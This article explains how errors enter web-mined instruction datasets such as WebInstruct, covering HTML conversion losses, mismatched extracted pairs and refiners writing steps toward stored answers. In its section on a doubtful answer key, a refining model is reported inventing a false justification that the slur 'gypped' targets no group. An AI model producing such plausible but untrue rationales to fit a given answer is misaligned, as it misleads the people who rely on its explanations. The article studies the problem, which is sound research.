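# Errors in instruction data mined from the web by language models, and their effect on the models trained on it

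## What are web-mined instruction datasets, and how do language models build them?

A web-mined instruction dataset is a collection of questions and answers that language models have extracted from web pages and cleaned up for training other language models. The best-documented case is WebInstruct, which holds about 10 million question-answer pairs, most of them exam-style problems in mathematics and science. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to improve the reasoning of openly available models without paying people to write exercises. Because machines do nearly all of the reading and rewriting, mistakes can enter such a dataset unnoticed, and a model trained on it may learn them.

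### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and an international convention on plant varieties.

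In instruction tuning, developers train a base model further on pairs, each made up of an instruction or question and its response. If a question requires reasoning, a good response also contains a rationale, the written steps that lead from the question to the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given response by raising the probability of each token in it. The model is therefore trained to imitate any wrong steps in the response as well as the right ones.

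In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), the model writes its own attempts at a question and is rewarded for each one that a checking function matches to a stored reference answer. The stored answer is used only for grading, so the data does not need to include a written solution.

According to *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), SFT trains on triples of question, rationale and answer, while RLVR uses only questions and answers. A pair with a correct answer but a wrong explanation is therefore a bad example for SFT but still usable for RLVR.

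Bad pairs are a concern because they could make a model less reliable, meaning that people could depend less on its answers. Some researchers leave accuracy out of their definition of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in wording or surroundings, predictability (a system that states 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time) and safety, meaning how much damage failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to look past averages: most failures of AI agents are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. For training data, the everyday sense of reliability is more useful, and it includes accuracy and truthfulness as well as calibrated confidence and safe conduct. Wrong pairs could in principle damage any of these.

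### Why builders mine the web

Builders can pay people to write pairs, but the cost rises quickly with the number of pairs. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) prices text by the time it takes to type, assuming 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. WebInstruct has about 5 billion tokens, or somewhat under 4 billion words. At that rate, typing it would cost around $8 million, not counting the time needed to solve the problems. Text already on the web has historically cost developers almost nothing to collect. Yue and colleagues point out that human-written collections are also narrow, because most reuse a few standard tasks from academic language research.

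Having a model invent question-and-answer pairs is far cheaper than having people write them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a question with a worked answer, because the examples record which of two responses is better. According to Yue and colleagues, however, models that write pairs from scratch often hallucinate, and their questions stay close to the seed examples that builders give the models.

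Mining may offer a compromise between the two. Teachers, students and forum users have already posted enormous numbers of questions and answers online, across many subjects. But these are scattered through billions of pages, among advertisements, menus and unrelated discussion, so a person or a program has to extract them.

Researchers differ on whether to classify web-mined instruction data as curated or synthetic. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) lists WebInstruct under curation of existing text rather than synthesis. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, count it among the fully automated synthetic methods. Both descriptions fit, because the questions came from web pages, but a model rewrote them and in many cases wrote most of the response.

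### The WebInstruct pipeline

The work falls into three stages, which Yue and colleagues name recall, extraction and refinement.

Recall is the search for pages likely to contain exercises. Yue and colleagues crawled 100,000 exam problems from several educational websites and took 100,000 random documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as counterexamples. They used both sets to train a fastText classifier, a small program that sorts texts by the words and short word sequences in them. The classifier is fast enough to run over an entire crawl, but it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

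The first pass retrieved 100 billion tokens. Yue and colleagues grouped the pages by website, set a minimum of 1,000 pages per site, and gave GPT-3.5 a list of roughly 600,000 sites, from which it selected about 50,000 that might contain instruction data. They then retrained the classifier, using pages from the selected sites as positive examples and pages from the other sites and the general crawl as negatives. The first-pass pages were used only for this training and then discarded. The retrained classifier retrieved 40 billion tokens, and 18 million documents remained after GPT-4 reviewed the sites again. The GPT models selected websites but wrote none of the text, so Yue and colleagues can describe the dataset as free of GPT-4 distillation (training on GPT-4's own output).

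Hand-written rules first strip advertisements, site information and leftover HTML from each page. Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, then extracts any question-answer pairs from the remaining text, guided by a few worked examples in its prompt. It found roughly 5 million pairs in 30% of the documents, or about one for each page that had any. Many of these pairs still contained unrelated text or broken formatting, and a large portion gave an answer with no explanation of how to reach it.

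Refinement is meant to mend both faults. Two refiners, Qwen-72B and Mixtral-22B×8 (a model from the French company Mistral), reformat each pair they receive, and where the answer comes without an explanation they try to supply the intermediate steps that lead to it. Yue and colleagues used two models for the sake of variety. The final count is 10 million pairs, twice the number of candidates, which is what one would expect if each refiner rewrote every candidate. In that case much of the dataset consists of the same question in two wordings, and a fault in an extracted pair has two chances to reach the finished data. (The model names here follow the method section of the paper; in their introduction Yue and colleagues give Mixtral as the extractor and the smaller Mixtral-8×7B as one of the refiners.)

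About 87% of the finished pairs come from exam-style pages and 13% from forums. Science, broadly defined, makes up 82% of the pairs, and mathematics is by far its largest subject.

### Designs in which the model writes more

Extraction works only on pages that already contain a question and its answer. Jiang and colleagues identify this as WebInstruct's main limitation, and several later designs avoid it by having the model write more of the text.

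Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalReasoning*, write a new question for an existing text. A model first rates documents from two pretraining collections on qualities such as technical depth, correctness and the amount of reasoning they contain. For documents that score highly on depth and reasoning, it composes a self-contained question based on the content. It also adds a short reference answer if it judges that the document supports one, as it did for 82% of the 2.8 million questions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then writes a full response to each question. The document therefore stands behind the question and the reference answer, but the long response comes from the model's own knowledge, and the two can disagree. (In their comparison of datasets, Yuan and colleagues put WebInstruct at 13 million questions, against the 10 million pairs that its builders report.)

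WebR, a method from Jiang and colleagues, builds instruction-response pairs from web pages, whether or not the pages contain a question. In one branch of the method, a model makes up a rewriting request that suits the page, such as a 200-word summary with headings. The request and the raw page together become the instruction, and the model's rewrite becomes the response. In the other branch, the model guesses what question the page would answer, drafts a response without the page, and then uses the page to revise the draft. For example, a page about a research group in the British cannabis trade yielded a question about that group's main objectives. In half of the cases, the model works on a section of the page instead of the whole. The pages come from Common Crawl (70%), a collection of mathematical web text (15%) and the code-hosting site GitHub (15%), and the first branch supplies twice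 as many pairs as the second. After removing near-duplicates, Jiang and colleagues had 100,000 pairs. They built the set once with Llama3-70B-Instruct and once with GPT-4o-mini, and the GPT-4o-mini version cost $38.57 in fees. WebR can use almost any page, but a person may never have asked the question or written the answer, so there may be no original pair to compare the result with.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) start with questions from real users. They gathered about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction sets, filtered them, and turned some 18 million into templates by replacing specific names and situations with labelled blanks. A retrieval model matches each document with six templates it could plausibly complete. A small model then fills the blanks from the document and assembles an answer, mostly by copying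 excerpts, and a judge model discards the weaker pairs. This produces more than a billion pairs, enough to train a model from scratch on them alone. The characteristic risk of this method is a bad match, in which a template requires information that the document only partly contains.

### One pair, stage by stage

An example pair in the appendix of Yue and colleagues' paper shows where errors can occur, though it contains no serious one. The question asks for the distance from the point (3/2, 3/2) to the line −37x/10 − 21y/10 − 7/2 = 0. The extracted answer gives only the result, 61√(2/905), or about 2.87.

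That answer is correct, but the person or program that created the page could have made a sign error or stored the wrong answer key. No later stage of WebInstruct is designed to solve the problem again, so a wrong answer would probably have ended up in the dataset.

Before a language model reads the page, software has to turn its HTML into plain text. Fractions and root signs on web pages depend on markup or images, and a converter that drops them could reduce this answer to "61 2 905", making the number impossible to recover. Researchers have paid less attention to this step than to filtering and deduplication, according to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), a study of pretraining data. The study ran the same cleaning pipeline on the output of three converters, and 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one of them. The choice of converter therefore affects which pages get into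 a dataset, as well as how legible they are.

The extracting model must then identify where the question starts and ends and which answer belongs to it. On a page with thirty similar exercises, it could attach the answer to a different exercise or miss a condition that appears only once, at the top of the page. In the distance problem, the only visible flaw at this point is the missing brackets around the coordinates.

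The refiner put the brackets in. It already had the question and the answer, so it then had to write the steps between them. It stated the general formula, d = |Ax₀ + By₀ + C| / √(A² + B²), and substituted the numbers correctly. The next step should be to work out the fraction, which comes to 12.2/√18.1 and equals the stored answer, 61√(2/905). The refined text skips this arithmetic and goes straight from the substitution to the stored answer, with a remark about simplifying further. The explanation is correct because the stored answer was right, but a wrong answer could have followed the same remark and read just as smoothly.

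Filtering is the last step in most designs, and WebInstruct does little of it. Yue and colleagues removed pages that share a run of ten words with the questions or answers in their test sets, which reduces overlap with the test data but doesn't check whether answers are correct. They mention human review and a trained selection model as future work. Other builders check individual pairs. In FineInstructions, a judge model grades each pair from 1 to 5 and keeps those with a 4 or better, but its scale runs from "irrelevant" to a direct answer without padding, so it measures relevance more than truth. For *Mimir* (2026), a small language model whose training data includes instructions made from text corpora, Gemma 4 31B drafts each example and audits it in a separate call. A gap in Gemma's knowledge could affect both the draft and the audit. Filters can also remove good pairs, and the finished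 dataset contains no record of them.

All these mistakes are either source errors, which were already on the web page, or pipeline errors, which conversion, extraction or refinement introduced. Different checks catch each kind. Comparing a finished pair with its page tests faithfulness, meaning how far the rewritten text keeps the sense of its source without adding unsupported claims or dropping anything essential. This test can expose pipeline errors but not source errors, because a faithful copy of a wrong answer still matches the page. To find a source error, someone has to work out the right answer independently.

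Even when a mistake is known, the original page is needed to tell whether the mistake came from the page or from the extracting model. In another pair from the same appendix, the question is which of four remarks is not an example of biased language, and the answer given is "I think I've been gypped", which contains an ethnic slur. The quiz's answer key may have been wrong, or the model may have copied the wrong option, and the extracted pair would look the same in either case.

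## What is lost when question-answer pairs are pulled out of web pages?

A question can lose part of its meaning before any language model reads it, when a converter turns HTML, the markup that tells a browser how to lay out a page, into plain text. (Researchers usually call the converter an extractor, although it does a different job from the model that later extracts pairs.)

### From HTML to plain text

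The converter must separate a page's content from its menus and advertisements, then write that content as a single string of characters. Either step can damage exercises.

Older converters use rules. One, jusText, splits a page into blocks and keeps those that resemble prose, judging by their length, their share of links and how many common words such as "the" they contain. Formulas and code contain few common words. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues found that jusText often drops code blocks and generally removes tables. Two other widely used converters, trafilatura and resiliparse, keep more of this material but often damage it. Trafilatura collapses line breaks and strips the indentation from code, which in a language like Python changes what the program does. It also drops the contents of some table cells. Resiliparse separates columns with spaces and sometimes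 runs two columns together.

Formulas are especially easy to lose because the web has no standard way of writing them. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nemotron-CC-Math* that one site stores LaTeX (the typesetting code that mathematicians write) and has a script draw it, another uses MathML (a set of tags for mathematics), and a third inserts a picture. Sites also change their method over time, which breaks extraction rules written for the old one. Common Crawl often lacks a page's scripts and style files, so a converter cannot rely on drawing the page as a browser would and reading off the result. Text-only datasets also omit pictures, so a question about "the shaded region" is left without the figure it refers to.

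Conversion is easier when the publisher labels each problem and solution. *OpenStaxQA* (2025) collected exercises from 43 open textbooks in three languages. The textbooks' web pages put problems and solutions in separate tags, so a simple program could match them without a language model. *OpenStaxQA* still had to convert MathML to LaTeX, and tried several libraries before finding one that did so reliably. WebInstruct draws on too many sites for anyone to write rules for each.

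### Damage that a refiner can and cannot undo

Suppose a quiz page has a question about the value of 2 to the power 10, with the answer 1024. The HTML for the expression is `2<sup>10</sup>`, where the tags make the 10 a superscript. If a converter deletes the tags but keeps the characters, the expression becomes "210". The correct answer then looks wrong, and nothing in the extracted text shows why.

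A well-trained refiner might recognise 1024 as a power of two and guess that an exponent was lost, but most answers give no such hint. Suppose the page asks for the remainder when 2 to the power 10 is divided by 7, which is 2. After conversion, the question asks for the remainder when 210 is divided by 7, which is 0. Both are sensible exercises, but a refiner told to write the steps leading to the stored answer, 2, cannot reach it from the converted question by valid reasoning.

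Yue and colleagues print a pair that looks much worse but was refined successfully. The question asks for the asymptotes of Q(x) = (2x^2)/(x^2 − 5x − 6), the lines that its graph approaches. The extracted answer gives x = −1, x = 6 and y = 2, but with stray "/n" marks, presumably mangled line breaks. One directly follows the 6 and could be read as part of "6/n", 6 divided by n. The refiner removed the marks and worked out the answer by factoring the denominator into (x − 6)(x + 1), which gives the two vertical lines, and dividing the leading coefficients, 2 and 1, to get the horizontal one. It could do this because the question alone determines the answer, and the formula had survived in ordinary characters, with carets for the exponents.

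According to Yue and colleagues, extraction commonly destroys formatting and causes "unrecoverable errors". They give no count, but the two examples show that an error is unrecoverable when two different pages would have produced the same text. For instance, 2 to the power 10 and the number 210 both become "210", and a refiner, which works only from the extracted pair, can only guess which was on the page. It can fix other errors by deleting surplus characters or restoring anything that the remaining text determines.

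### How much the converter matters

Li and colleagues measured how such losses in pretraining data affect a model. For tables, they filtered Common Crawl for pages containing genuine data tables and converted them to text with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of one-fifth table pages and four-fifths general web text, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. A model that saw no table pages scored 1.1%, even with twice as much training, so the table pages converted by jusText added almost nothing on this test.

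For code, they took a partly trained model and continued training it on a mixture that was one-quarter web pages containing code. The table below shows average scores over five programming languages on HumanEval, a test in which the model completes short programs. The largest gap is 3.6 points, and the pages converted by jusText left the model slightly worse than no code pages. But when the team trained models from scratch, leaving out the code pages gave the best average whichever converter they used. They could not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. With smaller models, repeated runs on a general benchmark had a standard deviation of up to one point, so the result for tables is much firmer than the one-point difference between resiliparse and trafilatura on code.

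Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, compared converted text with the original page. Annotators marked up 545 pages rich in formulas, code or tables and wrote out the correct conversion of each. The score for code and formulas is calculated by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the output into the correct text, dividing by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracting the result from 1. A similar formula for tables compares the structure of rows and cells. The team's own converter, MinerU-HTML, uses a small language model to label each block of a page as content or clutter. The model can output only these labels, so it cannot invent text.

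| Converter | Code similarity | Formula similarity | Table similarity | WikiTableQuestions score | HumanEval average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |
| trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 3.7% | 24.0% |
| resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| jusText | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.6% | 21.4% |
| no table or code pages | – | – | – | 1.1% | 22.5% |

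The similarity columns come from Ma and colleagues, and the last two columns come from *Beyond a Single Extractor*. Resiliparse has the lowest similarity for tables, yet a model learned the most from its tables. This is probably because resiliparse keeps the contents of the cells but discards the markup that identifies them as a table. Losing the markup greatly lowers the structural score, but a model can still learn from numbers separated by spaces. Resiliparse also often drops the marks that show where a code block begins and ends, so its score of 0.06 probably overstates how much code it loses.

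The scores can also overstate a converter's accuracy. Losing the caret from "2^10" is one edit in four characters, which gives a similarity of 0.75. The same error in a formula of 40 characters gives 0.975, although the mathematics is just as wrong. An average of 0.94 therefore does not mean that 94% of formulas are intact.

Ma and colleagues designed both the converter and the benchmark. On an outside collection of nine older datasets, which compares only plain text, MinerU-HTML's lead over trafilatura was smaller, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. They also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same crawl, converted with each tool and filtered identically. The models averaged 50.8% across 13 tests with MinerU-HTML and 49.7% with trafilatura. None of these tests is mainly about mathematics or programming, where lost formatting should hurt most.

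Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics. They fetched pages listed in earlier mathematical datasets and rendered them with Lynx, a text-only browser that follows a page's layout. A language model then removed the clutter and put all formulas into LaTeX. An 8-billion-parameter model trained further on a mixture containing this data scored 44.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That was 9.6 points more than with FineMath and 12.6 more than with MegaMath, two of the datasets that supplied the page addresses. The new dataset also differed from these datasets in size and filtering, so better conversion may explain only part of the gain.

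All these training experiments concern pretraining on whole pages. The damage also affects question-answer pairs, because pages are converted to text before pairs are extracted, and a formula missing from the text will be missing from the pair. Yue and colleagues also cleaned their HTML mostly by rules, the approach that performed worst here. The score differences are harder to apply to pairs. A lost exponent is one flaw among thousands of words on a long page, but it can ruin a short pair. However, an extracting model can skip a garbled exercise, and a refining model can repair some of the rest. None of these experiments followed damaged pages through to finished pairs, so the net effect is unknown. The closest measurement is Ma and colleagues' score for forums and question-and-answer pages, based on how many five-word sequences match the correct text, on which MinerU-HTML reached 0.77 and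 trafilatura 0.58.

### Mistakes of the extracting model

Even with perfectly converted text, a model has to find each question and the answer that belongs to it. Under the annotation rules for *FlipVQA* (2025), a project that extracts pairs from PDFs, a pair is wrong if the answer belongs to a different question, if the pair contains text that isn't in the document, or if a large part is missing, such as half an answer. A figure that is missing or attached to the wrong question also counts as an error. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data*, report mismatched responses, missing answers and bad formatting in pairs extracted by Qwen2.5-72B, a newer relative of the model that extracted WebInstruct. They don't say how often each occurred.

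WebInstruct's own examples include likely cases of such loss. One extracted question asks for the two main ways of classifying minerals, and the answer lists four properties, which are luster, streak, breakage and hardness. The answer may belong to a neighbouring question, or someone may have posted it in this form. Another question asks for software that draws Venn diagrams. The answer is little more than a link to another page and a remark that the code there did not work on the site where the person was posting. The model may have copied this answer faithfully, but the page it copied from did not contain the useful part.

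*VisualWebInstruct* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025), a counterpart to WebInstruct that includes images, comes closest to measuring an error rate. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract 421,320 question-answer pairs from web pages. The same model then judged 85.7% of the pairs valid and 74% of the images clear and relevant. Because the model was checking its own work, it may have missed some of its mistakes. The review also focused on whether the question made sense and the image suited it, so the 85.7% figure is weak evidence of how often answers were attached to the wrong question.

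Their counts also show that some pairs lost their images. The review removed 60,305 pairs, but the number of pairs with an image fell by 89,584, so at least 29,000 pairs must have stayed in the dataset without their original image. Losing a logo or an advertisement would have improved a pair, but losing a diagram that the question depended on would have made the question unanswerable.

Missing answers were a larger problem. More than half of the questions that Jia and colleagues extracted had none. Some sites gave no answer, some showed it only to members, and others revealed it only after a click, so a crawler that saves the page as first loaded would miss it. Jia and colleagues filled the gaps with answers written by GPT-4o, which are a different kind of data from answers found on the web.

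WebInstruct has the same weakness. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) went back to its source pages for *General-Reasoner* to collect the answers again, and found that many sites showed them only to members or after complex interaction. They dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human-written answer, but don't report how many. Some pages may have changed since the original crawl, and the extracting model may have supplied its own answers where a page showed none.

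Forum threads make pairing harder, because the answer may be in any of several replies, among jokes, corrections and half-finished attempts. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, extracted pairs from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics. A small model first discarded the threads whose opening post was not a mathematical question, leaving 478,337 of about 1.08 million. Llama 3.1 70B then identified the solutions among the replies in each remaining thread. This produced about 650,000 pairs, so some questions appear with more than one solution.

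Mahdavi and colleagues had two different models rewrite every solution in their test set and removed the questions on which the final answers disagreed. They did not run this check on the training pairs, which were far more numerous. For *Omni-MATH* (2024), another test set, human annotators checked 1,100 questions from the same forum. Two annotators compared each recorded answer with the original replies, and 888 questions remained after those with discrepancies were removed. Some of the removed questions, about a fifth of the total, may have been dropped because the annotators disagreed rather than because the answers were faulty.

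### What selection leaves out

The largest loss may be the pages that never reach the extracting model. Yue and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct label WebInstruct's pairs by subject, and it labeled 68% as mathematics. It is unclear from their wording whether this is a share of all pairs or only of the science pairs. If it covers only the science pairs, mathematics makes up about 56% of all pairs. Most pairs also come from exam-style pages, and they acknowledge that the humanities and everyday conversation may be underrepresented.

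The seed problems came from many subjects to give broad coverage, but a classifier trained on quiz pages learns the vocabulary of quizzes. It will readily find a page that contains "which of the following", and it may miss a historian's essay that answers a question without stating it. The minimum number of pages per site then favours large commercial question banks over smaller sources, such as a lecturer's single page of worked solutions.

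GPT-3.5's choice of sites could reinforce these preferences. If it rejected a good site, the retrained classifier learned to reject similar pages elsewhere. Requiring a ready-made question and answer also favours mathematics, because such pairs are common in homework and much rarer in literary criticism.

VisualWebInstruct produced a similar mixture with a different method. Jia and colleagues started with about 30,000 images in subjects including accounting, biology and engineering, and used Google's image search to find pages with similar images. Mathematics made up 62.5% of the resulting dataset and physics 14.5%, while language and literature, social sciences and arts together made up 0.5%. This suggests that the supply of exercises on the web contributes to the skew, although the seed images also came from a site devoted to science and technical subjects.

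The converter's effect on selection also varies from site to site. Li and colleagues looked at websites with at least 50 pages surviving their filters. On about 27% of these sites, at least 60% of the surviving pages had passed with only one of the three converters. A builder who picks a different converter can therefore lose most of a site's surviving pages without intending to.

Developers can measure such imbalances and sometimes correct them. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduces a tool that labels web pages by topic and format, so developers can see how filtering has changed the mixture and adjust the proportions. But rebalancing question-answer pairs works only if enough material on the neglected subjects remains.

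Zhang and colleagues make selection narrower on purpose. Running a large model over every document is expensive, and many of the resulting pairs may be irrelevant to what the developer wants. Their method, EQUAL, chooses documents while extraction is under way. It first extracts pairs from a random 5% of the documents and uses them to train an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers, so that documents yielding similar pairs end up close together. It then sorts all the documents into 1,000 clusters. In each round it picks the cluster with the highest score, extracts pairs from a sample of its documents and updates the score, which for cluster j is

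S_j + α √(2 ln N / n_j).

S_j measures how closely the pairs extracted so far resemble a reference set, N is the total number of samples taken, and n_j is the number taken from cluster j. The second term favours rarely sampled clusters, so that one unlucky sample doesn't rule a cluster out permanently. The weight α shrinks as N grows, which shifts the method from exploring towards using the clusters already found to be good.

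Zhang and colleagues report 5 to 10 times less computation and 2.5% higher accuracy on two collections of more than a million documents each, one mathematical and one from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The reference sets were the training questions of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MBPP (short programming tasks), and both benchmarks were also among the tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing pairs that resemble the test, and coverage of other subjects could suffer. The score S_j also doesn't check correctness, so a pair with a wrong answer can resemble the reference set as closely as one with a right answer. Zhang and colleagues treat the quality of individual pairs as a separate problem.

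## Why do so many extracted answers lack reasoning, and what happens when a model supplies it?

Even when conversion and extraction leave a question-answer pair undamaged, it may contain no reasoning because the page never showed any. Yue and colleagues call this the most common problem in the pairs they extracted for WebInstruct, and link it to multiple-choice questions on quiz sites.

A quiz site needs only a letter or a number to mark its visitors' responses, and writing out a solution takes much longer. Most of WebInstruct's pairs come from exam-style pages, so missing solutions could affect a large part of the dataset. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, extracted 945,000 pairs from university textbooks and found that those answers, too, often left out crucial intermediate steps.

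### What a model learns from a bare answer

Supervised fine-tuning on a bare answer makes a model more likely to write that answer immediately after the question. This does no harm when the question is about the capital of Peru, but it can hurt on problems with several steps, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing down intermediate results lets the model use them in later steps, whereas starting with the final answer forces it to solve the whole problem within the computation for the first few tokens.

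In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much written reasoning raises models' scores. A model may reason in writing even when asked only for the answer, so the team also forced immediate answers by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. With written reasoning, the most accurate of the 36 models scored 2.7 points higher than when simply asked for an answer, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer immediately. The study varied the prompt and not the training, but a model that has learned to answer immediately is in much the same position as one forced to.

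How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), it raised the score of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on spotting anachronisms. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training with rationales on language-understanding tasks, and only one consistently beat training on labels alone. Missing reasoning therefore matters most for subjects like mathematics, the largest subject in WebInstruct.

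Training on bare answers can also harm a model's explanations, even where its accuracy holds up. *TLRD* (2026) fine-tuned models on labels alone to make predictions from tables of data. Some of the predictions were competitive, but the models almost completely lost the ability to explain them.

### Training on extracted and on refined pairs

To test refinement, Yue and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1 to 10 million pairs, either as extracted or refined. They also compared training the model to predict all the text of a pair with the usual SFT objective, which counts only the response. They evaluated the models on MATH, TheoremQA (problems that require applying a theorem) and ARC-C (school science questions). They report that accuracy on all three rose with more data and with SFT on the refined pairs.

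This supports refinement as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the added reasoning contributed, because the refiners also removed unrelated text, repaired formatting and reworded the questions.

The comparison by Fan and colleagues has the same difficulty, but more severe. Their pipeline resembles WebInstruct's, except that the refiner, DeepSeek-V3, also sees the source document. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3% across their tests after training on the full dataset, and 13.2% after training on a version without refinement. A lack of reasoning probably can't explain such a large drop. On six subject tests, mostly multiple choice, the model trained without refinement averaged 20%, which is less than expected from guessing. Many of its responses were probably in a form the grading program couldn't use. Refinement had also added missing context to the questions.

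Fan and colleagues then had a model search the refined pairs for any that still lacked reasoning, and had DeepSeek-V3 add it. Leaving out this second pass lowered the average by one point, to 57.3%. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of added reasoning, but it probably understates that effect because most answers had already gained an explanation in the first pass.

### Steps written towards a known answer

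WebInstruct's refiners receive the question together with its answer and try to complete the steps "leading to the given answer". Unlike someone solving the problem, a refiner doesn't need the steps to find the answer. The steps may be valid, but the procedure only requires that they end at the given answer.

In the distance problem, the arithmetic that the refiner skipped is short:

|−5.55 − 3.15 − 3.5| / √(13.69 + 4.41) = 12.2 / √18.1 ≈ 12.2 / 4.254 ≈ 2.87

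The exact form agrees too. Since 12.2 is 61/5 and 18.1 is 181/10, the quotient is 61√(10/4525), or 61√(2/905).

If the writer of the answer key had misread −7/2 as +7/2, the key would have been 26√(2/905), or about 1.22. The same refined text could have ended in that number, and the mismatch would have been visible only if the text had included the arithmetic. Even with the right key, the example still has some of the weakness of a bare answer, because it trains a model to jump from the substitution to 61√(2/905) without working anything out.

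Sometimes a refiner adds no steps. In another pair, the task is to put seven numbers in order, including −3π, 17/√3 and 47/7. The extracted answer is the sorted list, and the refined answer is the same list with an introductory phrase. A useful rationale would have given decimal values, such as 9.81 for 17/√3, to show why that number comes after 9. Yue and colleagues classify this pair as a bad case and the distance problem as a good one.

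### A false explanation for a doubtful key

Their good cases also include the quiz question whose answer key lists "I think I've been gypped" as the unbiased remark. The other three options are telling someone they are too short to reach something, asking whether a person is deaf, and calling a man "grandpa".

The refiner kept the key's answer and wrote a justification for it. The justification was that the other remarks show bias about height, hearing and age, whereas "gypped" is an informal word for being cheated that is potentially offensive but does not directly target a group by an attribute such as race.

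Dictionaries contradict this. According to Merriam-Webster's *Gyp* entry, which labels the word offensive, it likely comes from "Gypsy". The American Heritage Dictionary's *gyp* (2022) entry traces it to a prejudiced view of Romani people as thieves and petty swindlers. The remark therefore draws on a stereotype about an ethnic group. The comment about height is arguably a better answer, since it could be a statement of fact.

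Refinement added a false general claim about a word to a pair that had contained one doubtful choice. A model could apply that claim to other questions, and the explanation makes the error harder to notice. Yue and colleagues, in their note on this pair, praise the refined version for helping readers understand the reasoning behind the answer.

An experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* deliberately produced a similar effect, in which a model's explanation changed to fit its answer. Without intervention, the model stated a true premise and answered a question about sport correctly. When the researchers shifted its internal activations towards "yes" while it was answering, the answer flipped and the written reasoning included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

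### Solving the question without the answer

It is safer to have a model solve the question without seeing the stored answer and then compare the two answers, because writing an explanation for the stored answer would not reveal a disagreement. In the distance problem the answers should match, which would be good evidence that the stored one is right, because a solver is unlikely to arrive at 61√(2/905) by accident. In the quiz question, a solver might choose the remark about height, and the mismatch would mark the pair for review.

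Agreement is weaker evidence when there are only four options, and it is better evidence that the answer is right than that the steps are. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial grade-school problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Every solution in the training data was valid, but as the problems got harder, a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid derivation.

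A solver also produces nothing usable for questions it can't answer. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) addresses this by giving a model hints once it stops making progress. Training on the 768 problems the model solved unaided brought no gain (59.9%, against a baseline of 60.6%) on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Filtered datasets that included hinted solutions brought gains of more than four points. So some help with the answer can be worthwhile, although models trained on more heavily hinted data repeated themselves more and wrote more hints to themselves.

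Researchers can also test a rationale after a model has written it, by removing the answer and checking where the steps lead. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) used this check on explanations of students' errors. A model was given a student's wrong answer and wrote reasoning that might have produced it. Many of the explanations looked plausible, but following their steps did not lead to that answer. In the distance problem, the same check would give 2.87 even if the key were 1.22.

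### Does seeing a correct answer still do harm?

Suppose that every stored answer is right. Rationales written towards those answers could still be poor training material, because the trained model will have to reason without seeing the answer first. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how strongly a visible answer guides the writing. For a question Q, an answer A and a rationale R of T tokens, they calculate

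(1/T) Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)],

where H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next. A high value means that seeing the answer made the next word much easier to predict. A model that later reasons from the question alone won't have that guidance.

Telling the model writing the rationales to withhold the answer until the end didn't help. The rationales shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the answer's influence on each token rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on the team's normalised scale. The team attributes this to the model having to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

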